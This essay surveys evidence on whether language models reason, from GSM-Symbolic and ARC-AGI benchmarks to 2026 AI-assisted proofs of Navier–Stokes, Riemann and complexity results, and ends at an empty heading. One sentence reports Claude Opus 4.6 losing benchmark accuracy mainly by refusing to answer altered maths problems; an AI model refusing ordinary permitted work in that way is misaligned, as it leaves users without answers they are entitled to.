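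GSM8K is a public set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, and by 2024 the best models solved about 95% of them. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each by swapping names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored somewhat lower on the new versions, and lower still when the researchers added one or two clauses to the problems.

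Accuracy fell most when problems included facts that sound relevant but are not. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such additions cut accuracy by up to 65%. Even o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained with rewards to write long chains of thought, fell from about 95% to 77%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns and do not reason.

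Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 to the statistics behind the smaller drops. A model that solves 90% of such problems on average will, by chance, vary by about three points either way from one set of 100 problems to another. Much of the variation between versions was about what chance would produce, and for many models the average drop was too small to be statistically significant. The drops from irrelevant facts are much too large to be explained this way. A careful reader would not subtract the small kiwis, though a defender of the models can point out that school problems rarely contain useless information, so a reader may reasonably assume that the small kiwis matter.

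Models from 2025 still had this weakness. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) found that every model it tested lost accuracy on the GSM-Symbolic problems. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) records a conversation in which OpenAI's o3, a stronger successor to o1, tried to use numbers from irrelevant sentences.

By 2026 the best models had mostly stopped making this mistake on school problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and applied seven kinds of change, each at several strengths. Irrelevant context made performance collapse only for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

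Results on harder problems are similar for the strongest models and worse for the rest. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the form of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell far more for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and two of them, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell to zero on some of the changes. The paper argues that these models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer, which is a different kind of failure.

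Researchers can still find changes to problems that cause the strongest models to make mistakes. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), which uses problems from a mathematical olympiad for AI, reports drops in accuracy when its organisers renamed variables, inserted distractions or moved a problem to another setting. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common such weaknesses are. Tests like these also do not identify the cause of the mistakes. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) notes that earlier studies that added irrelevant facts to problems did not find which part of a model's computation goes wrong.

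The weakness looks more like one that better training can reduce than a permanent inability. This counts against Mirzadeh and colleagues' broad conclusion, but we can't tell whether models learned to reason more generally or just trained on more problems containing distractions. The published tests gave developers an obvious kind of problem to train on.

### The same puzzle, but longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested the effect of length directly, using puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. A simulator checked every move the models wrote.

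Models trained to produce long chains of thought had no advantage over ordinary ones on the easiest puzzles, but did better on medium-sized ones. The accuracy of both kinds collapsed beyond a certain size, which was about ten disks on the Tower of Hanoi. The models wrote shorter chains of thought near that point, and giving the models the solution algorithm in the prompt barely helped. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus took the Apple results as confirmation that chains of thought are less than they appear to be, and described reasoning models as an attempt to rescue language models from inherent limitations.

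Alex Lawsen, a researcher at a philanthropic foundation, published a reply within days, with the Claude model listed as co-author. Its first main objection was that some models had reached limits on how much they could write, and had written that they were stopping for that reason. Its second was that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, and the Apple team had counted every attempt at them as a failure. In that puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river without anyone being left with the wrong companion, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they wrote one easily.

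Lawsen later said he had meant the reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors. The objection about River Crossing is correct. The objection about length is right for the largest towers, because 15 disks take 32,767 moves, or about 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. It is wrong for ten disks, which need only about 10,000 tokens. The program is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and its solution appears all over the internet.

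In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments. Models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when tested only on solvable versions. On the Tower of Hanoi, models struggled at around eight disks even when they could give the answer in stages, so the output limit did not fully explain their difficulty.

Uncorrected errors would explain most of the collapse without any special failure of reasoning. A player who makes one unnoticed mistake per thousand moves completes 10 disks only 36% of the time and 15 disks practically never. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested this idea in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They had each call to a small model choose only one move, took a vote among several calls for every move, and solved 20 disks, or 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They also supplied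 the strategy, so the result shows that a language model can reliably execute a known procedure inside the right software, but not that it could have found the procedure.

Later models have done well on long tasks, though the tasks are different. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed, which takes many thousands of actions. Many walkthroughs of that game have been published. The 2026 proofs of open problems also required long arguments, which nobody had published before.

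### Familiar tasks with the rules changed

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 and three other models 11 familiar tasks, each in an ordinary version and one with a changed rule. For example, 45 + 38 is 83 in base ten but 84 in base nine. In other changed versions, a programming language counted list positions from one instead of zero, or chess knights and bishops started on each other's squares. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the models understood the new rules.

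The models usually did better than chance under the changed rules but much worse than under the ordinary ones. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and far less accurate in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use often, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anybody uses. If it applied one general method of addition, its accuracy should not depend on how common a base is. People are also slower and less accurate in base 9, as Wu and colleagues acknowledged, but a person with time and paper would get most of the sums right. The models of 2023 had learned partly general methods that worked best on problems similar to their training data.

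In these tests, the researchers stated each changed rule, and it was still close to one the models knew. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, is harder because the solver has to discover the rule.

### How an ARC puzzle works

A puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed hole with yellow, for example. The solver then gets a new input and must produce its output grid with every cell correct. The puzzles require only basic knowledge of things like objects, counting and symmetry, which Chollet thinks everyone shares.

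Each puzzle has its own rule and the organisers keep the scoring puzzles hidden, so a solver can't rely on memorised answers, though it can practise on similar puzzles. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires a skill rather than how many skills it already has.

For years language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, and late that year an early version of o3 reached 87.5% using a huge amount of computing power. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, combined more rules in each puzzle. The best entry in that year's competition, which limits computing power and allows no internet access, scored 24.03%, according to the *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) technical report.

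ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are now close to solved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, matching earlier top scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the competition results of December 4, 2026, the winning entry reached 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and four teams passed the 85% required for the grand prize. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the same figures and adds that the system used open-source AI.

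However, a high score on these grids may not require general intelligence. One competitor's model, trained from scratch and tiny by modern standards at 76 million parameters, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, well above the best competition entry of the year before. This suggests that clever specialised training can raise scores substantially on this format.

### Games without instructions

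ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to work out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved every game, while every leading model scored below 1%.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. On each level the organisers compare the number of actions the model took with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players, and they square the ratio:

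level score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%, and one that needs 26% more on every level scores 63%. The percentages therefore understate how often a model succeeds.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises ARC Prize's study of 160 early runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models often identified what an action did but failed to work out how the game as a whole worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified within a few steps that one button rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to rotate the container and then pour to copy a target picture. Models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they had read about, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following the wrong rules. Critics would predict these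 errors from systems that match patterns.

Within nine months the scores rose to the level of skilled humans. The table gives results from two kinds of setup. The standard setup uses the same software for every company's model. The other keeps the model's earlier reasoning from one action to the next, in whatever way its developer's service supports.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Earlier reasoning retained |
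|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The model wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. This is close to a textbook description of reasoning about an unfamiliar system, but it is based on text the model wrote, which may not match the model's internal computation.

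The two setups give such different results that some people doubt what the scores measure. In July the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought after every action, which left the model like a chess player who forgets after each move why they made it. When OpenAI ran the model through its own service, with the reasoning retained and older material summarised, its score rose to 38.3%. It also solved all six levels of the paint game, while no leading model had got past the first level in the official results. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply that a setup built for the benchmark is off limits, but general settings available to every customer are fair, provided they are reported with the results, along with the cost.

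Chollet's distinction seems right, because a setup with hints about the games would measure the intelligence of whoever wrote the hints. In an early experiment with hand-made software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the software's builders knew and 0% on one they did not. Keeping a model's own notes gives it no knowledge of any game, but the size of the effect still fits the conclusion of a survey of more than 300 papers by Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026). *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* describes reasoning in language models as a family of behaviours that depend on scale, memory, supervision and the form of the test, and warns that gains on a benchmark may not come from more general ability.

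A more serious worry is that developers trained their models on similar games. Hiding the test puzzles prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it can still be trained on similar ones. The *ARC Prize 2025* report argued that the reasoning of that year's models still depended on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge, and that this creates a new form of contamination. For example, a Gemini model used the colour code of ARC puzzles although the prompt did not mention it.

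An independent benchmark gives some support to the worry. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote down the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in an unusual way. Ning considers this typical of training on data from the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Opus 5 is now several months behind the best models, and the Witness result is not evidence about them.

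Even so, the scores count against the view that current methods could not pass ARC-AGI. Models built on the same general recipe made the gain within a year, on games whose exact rules they had not seen. If training on one genre of game produces skill at new games in that genre, the remaining question is how wide a genre such training can cover. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can create new ideas rather than apply known ones.

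### A test on which newer models did worse

Hector Zenil's group at King's College London distrusts tests designed around human intelligence, including ARC. Its own test, *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2026), measures understanding by compression. A system that understands 0101010101 can replace the digits with the short rule "repeat 01".

The researchers gave language models 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that reproduces each. They sorted correct answers into real formulas, lists of the positions where a one occurs, and plain copies of the sequence. The score is

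φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂ / 10 + δ₃ρ₃ / 100

ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers that are real formulas, lists of positions and copies, respectively. Each δ measures, from 0 to 1, how much simpler the answers are than the sequences. A perfect system would score 1, and a system that copied everything would score less than 0.01.

| Model | Real formulas | Lists of positions | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
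| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models became worse at abstraction while improving on tests that humans designed. They also conclude that further progress requires combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules. Marcus endorsed an early version of the study in King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) as evidence that language models are not moving towards real intelligence.

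The scores do not support such a strong conclusion. All the models scored below 0.05 out of 1, so the decline from ChatGPT-4.5 to GPT-5.2 is from listing positions to getting everything wrong. Copying the sequence would have counted as correct, and GPT-5.2 can certainly copy a short string of digits. It may have tried to find real formulas and failed, or the bare prompt may have led it to answer in a form that the scoring did not accept. Neither explanation would show that GPT-5.2 is worse at abstraction than an older model that did not look for formulas.

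A short string that looks random often has no shorter description, so copying it is the best possible answer, but the test penalises copying. The models did much better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers, but the researchers left these out of the main score because they attributed the success to memory. They may be right, though the higher scores alone aren't enough to establish that. The system that scored a perfect 1 is the researchers' own method, which uses a precomputed table of short programs. They also used this method to define complexity. In the separate experiment on predicting the next digit, they tested three specialised forecasting models and no chatbots.

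Zenil has become less dismissive. In *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (Nautilus, 2026), he calls the deep-learning school "more right than I believed at the beginning". He thinks language models compress a model of the world and do some very basic abstract reasoning. He credits the recent mathematical successes to systems that connect language models to symbolic tools, such as programs. This is an objection to the narrow claim that pretraining alone is enough, but not to the broad claim, because the recipe has included tools for some time and an agent that could write and run programs might search for short formulas much as Zenil's own method does.

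### Does reward add reasoning or bring it out?

Models' scores on almost all these tests rose after developers began rewarding correct solutions. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, asked whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more often. They compared models before and after the training and let each try every problem many times. Their measure, called pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p,

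pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 1% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises its rate on A to 60% but lowers its rate on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average success rate is 20 times higher. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model has a 92% chance of solving A at least once and a 99% chance of solving B, while the trained model is virtually certain to solve A but never solves B.

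Yue and colleagues found that, in mathematics, programming and problems with images, the trained models did better when each model had a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On 30 competition problems with 1,024 attempts each, the base model solved every problem that the trained model solved, plus four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training concentrates a model on reasoning it could already produce and narrows its range.

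Many attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly by luck. The answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the correct one. Yue and colleagues anticipated this and checked solutions to hard problems by hand. For most of those problems, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) went further and counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By that measure, trained models could stay ahead of base models even with many attempts.

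The amount of training may matter more. The models in Yue's study were fairly small and had been trained by reward only briefly. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider mix of tasks. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the base model failed at however many attempts it had. So Yue and colleagues described the training of their day accurately, but their result is not a limit on training by reward in general.

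Even if their finding held everywhere, it would matter less to the scaling argument than it first appears. Any model that gives every token some probability will eventually produce every possible proof. But nobody could use a model that finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, unless checking took very little effort. Raising that rate to one in two would in practice create an ability, whether or not the reasoning was already somewhere in the base model.

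### Can an imitation of reasoning be reasoning?

A sceptic could accept all the recent scores and still hold that the models only produce text that looks like reasoning. The best-known expression of this view is the "stochastic parrot", a metaphor Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 for a system that strings together likely words without reference to their meaning.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that the parrot metaphor fitted earlier language models but no longer fits current ones. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and they hold that a system can have this ability purely in its behaviour. A model that writes out steps, tests them, finds a mistake and tries another route is using its own output to reach a result it did not have before, whereas a parrot gains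 nothing from hearing itself repeat a sentence. Kempt and Lavie add that children learn much of their reasoning by copying others, and that adults often use methods whose principles they do not understand.

Kempt and Lavie discuss a rival account by the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who distinguish computation from causal reasoning. Felin and Holweg argue that people hold theories about what causes what, so they can rule something out as impossible even when the data seem to suggest it. A language model, they argue, has no such theories, only relations between inputs and outputs, so it must remain an unreliable reasoner. Kempt and Lavie reply that few people reason like Aristotle or Newton, and that comparing models with the best human reasoners sets a standard most humans would fail. They would rather ask whether a machine reasons at a human level than whether it reasons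 the way humans do.

That is the right question for anyone interested in superintelligence, which is a matter of ability. The reply about Aristotle and Newton is less helpful there, because a superintelligence would have to surpass them. Felin and Holweg's claim can also be tested by experiment, since a system without causal theories should fail when it has to discover how an unfamiliar world works. The early runs on ARC-AGI-3 looked like that kind of failure, but the runs from September onwards do not.

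Kempt and Lavie concede that simulated reasoning is brittle. A wrong step can invalidate everything after it, misleading inputs easily cause errors, and the model lacks the common sense to notice that a conclusion is absurd. They also cite an experiment in which a model still solved the task when meaningless filler tokens replaced the written steps, so the written chain of thought is not necessarily the process that produces the answer. A critic can therefore accept that the models reason and still hold one form of the gap objection, that their reasoning will always break down on problems far enough from their training. To support that claim after 2026, the critic needs to point to problems on which the breakdown has not shrunk as the models improved.

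## What do the mathematical proofs of 2026 show?

Open mathematical problems test for recall better than puzzles do, because a model cannot remember a proof that nobody has written. The proofs of 2026 are therefore the strongest evidence against the claim that language models only recombine what they have read. How strong that evidence is depends on whether "recombine" means copying an existing argument with small changes, which would be a serious limitation, or combining known techniques in a new way, which is how human mathematicians do most of their work.

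The test works only if the problem is unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom runs the website that lists these problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, he replied that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

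### Known tools in new places

Seven months later an OpenAI model did solve one of Erdős's best-known problems, which he posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly distance 1 apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while four points that form two equilateral triangles with sides of length 1 and a shared side give five. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the central conjecture about the problem.

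The model used existing tools that apparently nobody had applied to this problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had invented nothing fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought people had made little progress probably because they believed the conjecture. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and he expected models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. If so, part of the models' advantage is that they try problems people have given up on.

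A result from August is harder to describe that way. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic presented this as an extension of mathematicians' ideas. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who has won the Fields Medal, was more generous. He told Scientific American that the problem had needed a "new real idea" and that the result seemed to supply one.

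### Navier–Stokes: the last step of a human strategy

The prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations asks whether a smooth flow in three-dimensional space can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite in finite time. OpenAI's agents proved in September that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a flow out of infinitely many layers, each well behaved.

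A simplified example shows how infinitely many harmless layers can add up to a singularity. Suppose the first layer takes half a second to double the fluid's speed in some region. The second takes a quarter of a second to double it again in a region half as wide, the third takes an eighth of a second, and so on. The layers take one second in total, and by then the speed has doubled infinitely many times.

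The real construction is far more delicate, and the hard part is the outside force that drives the fluid. The prize rules require a smooth force, so its slope, the slope of its slope, and every further slope must stay finite. Suppose the force in layer k has strength f and acts over a width of 1/2ᵏ. Its slope is about f × 2ᵏ, and the slope of the slope is about f × 4ᵏ. If f shrinks by a factor of four from each layer to the next, the slope shrinks toward zero, but the slope of the slope is equally large in every layer, and the slope after that grows without limit. For the force to be smooth, f has to shrink faster than any fixed factor per layer. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced singularities with forces that were not smooth enough, and the agents found a cascade that met the requirement.

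OpenAI chose the problem because of a rumour that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved a prize problem. The two had been working on the Spanish strategy with language models, but had in fact solved the version for fluids without friction. OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, which amounts to about 100 years of agent time if they all worked for the full 88 hours. Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

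Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from his and Alpöge's work on OpenAI's models. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. Even the rumour of a solution was useful, because it gave anyone who believed it a reason to spend millions on the problem.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. That seems fair, since they invented the strategy, and it makes Navier–Stokes the weakest of the famous results as evidence of original ideas. The result still counts as evidence of something, because they had not managed the last step themselves.

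### Four thousand problems, one prompt each

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved or advanced 372 open problems. They took relatively little effort to produce. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company gave about 4,000 problems to the model that solved Navier–Stokes, and that the average solution used about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with its public models. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

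One result was a faster method of multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers). The school method for two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. Researchers had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and the model lowered it to 2.25. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared this to Bob Beamon's long jump. Nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice. The release also included a proof of the unique games conjecture, on which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for much of her career.

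The model failed on more than nine problems in ten. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, pointed this out in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) and added that none of the results brings anyone closer to settling P versus NP, the central question of his field. OpenAI has not published the list of failures, which would be some of the best evidence on whether the model's ideas are new. If the failures were concentrated on problems that need new concepts, critics would have a strong case that the model recombines existing ideas. If they were scattered at random, more attempts might solve many of them.

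OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after the release and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). At release, 127 of the solved problems had a proof in Lean. By a later count, about 42% of the main results had one.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis matters because the zeros of the zeta function control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If it is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below x is never off by more than about √x × log x / (8π). When x is a trillion, the error is at most 1.1 million in a count of about 37.6 billion.

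Alpöge announced the proof on November 20. He chose the problem and, by his own account, the general approach. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his note describing how he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and worked out where the same combination might apply to the real problem, before Claude outpaced him.

His example of what Claude contributed starts from an older argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis for a different number system. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions an equation can have by building a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, with each solution a repeated root, as 3 is a double root of (x − 3)². A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is a root m times, there are at most d/m solutions. If d = 100 and m = 10, there are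 at most ten.

The method needs a way to detect repeated roots, usually by differentiating. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation, and Alpöge compares the task to differentiating them. He and Claude imitated repeated roots with a chain of theta lifts, an operation from another part of number theory. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain about √X steps long, or about 1,000 steps when X is a million. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

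The work took about six weeks. His timeline begins on October 6 with an OpenAI result on Stepanov determinants and ends on November 16, so the proof also drew on a new result from a competitor's model. The amount of computing power used is unknown.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. A checker can verify that each step follows from earlier ones, but people must still make sure that the code states the right theorem and that the checker has no bugs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers did this within a day. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the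 proof. Sutherland also ran his own tests, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

Strogatz called Alpöge and Claude "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Alpöge's skill mattered. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) thinks Alpöge has been better than perhaps anyone else at steering AI towards new theorems, but does not know how much of this is due to skill and how much to having better models and more computing power.

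### Two results in complexity theory

Anthropic reports that its model found the core algorithm for refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input, so human steering cannot explain the refutation, at least in Anthropic's case. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

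OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2 to the power of n × log log n / √log n steps, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). As a share of n, the exponent falls extremely slowly, but it eventually drops below any fixed c, so the hypothesis is false. The table uses 1 for the formula's hidden constant and base-2 logarithms.

| Number of variables, n | Exponent as a share of n |
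|---|---|
| 2¹⁶, or 65,536 | 1.00 |
| 2⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁹ | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ | 0.50 |

The result overturns a belief about what computers can do in principle, and for now it is no use for solving real problems.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found nearly identical proofs on the same day, October 16, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. One explanation is that the ingredients were already in the published literature and both models had just become good enough to combine them, which would favour the view that the models recombine existing ideas. But human experts had the same literature for more than 25 years. One of them, Ryan Williams of MIT, had publicly doubted the hypothesis, so a shared belief that it was true does not fully explain why nobody found the algorithm.

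Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis took one good algorithm, but the proof that VP ≠ VNP, found by an internal Claude model in November, had to rule out every possible algorithm of a certain kind. No search through candidate algorithms could do that, however long it ran. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the problem with a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are a, b, c and d. Its determinant is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 matrix, each has more than six billion terms. A shortcut called Gaussian elimination gives the determinant in about 1,500 operations, and the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Claude's proof shows that as matrices grow, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial.

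### Are the ideas new?

Critics can fairly say that all of these proofs build on earlier work. Sutherland notes in Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* that the Riemann proof builds on decades of research. Any human proof would too, so critics who object on these grounds need a standard that separates ordinary recombination from originality.

Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, gave one in March, before any of these results. In an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, he said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's description of theta lifts playing the role of repeated roots sounds like such a connection.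 Experts have not yet digested the proof, so that judgment rests mostly on the word of one of its discoverers. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, said he doesn't think any human was about to find the proof, though he expects simpler ones to follow.

The number of possible proofs is also evidence against the idea that the models merely recombine known techniques. Suppose a proof has ten steps and each could use any of 1,000 techniques. There are 10³⁰ possible sequences, so a model that combined techniques blindly would never find the right one. If something confirmed each right step immediately, 10,000 tries would be enough. But Lean confirms only that a statement is true, and most true statements don't help prove the theorem. A model that finds a long proof must have some sense of which true statements are worth proving, and this is the best argument that the proofs required reasoning.

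Problem selection is a reason for caution about the October results, since a model that attempts 4,000 problems will solve the ones that happen to suit it. It is not much of an objection to the Riemann proof because, as Zvi notes in his post, people had for years beforehand named solving that problem as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

Some mathematicians doubt that a proof nobody understands serves the purpose of mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes several critics, including Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who said that the purpose is to answer the question "why?" and that the Riemann proof does not. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered all the mathematics in it. Soon after OpenAI's September announcement of its Navier–Stokes proof, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI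 companies risked closing off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

The models were much better at writing proofs, which a computer can grade, than at explaining them, even though both are part of mathematics. Lean can check a proof but not an explanation. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. Alpöge released his Riemann proof only as code, and OpenAI had three people spend ten days making its 3-SAT proof readable.

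### Does the ability carry over?

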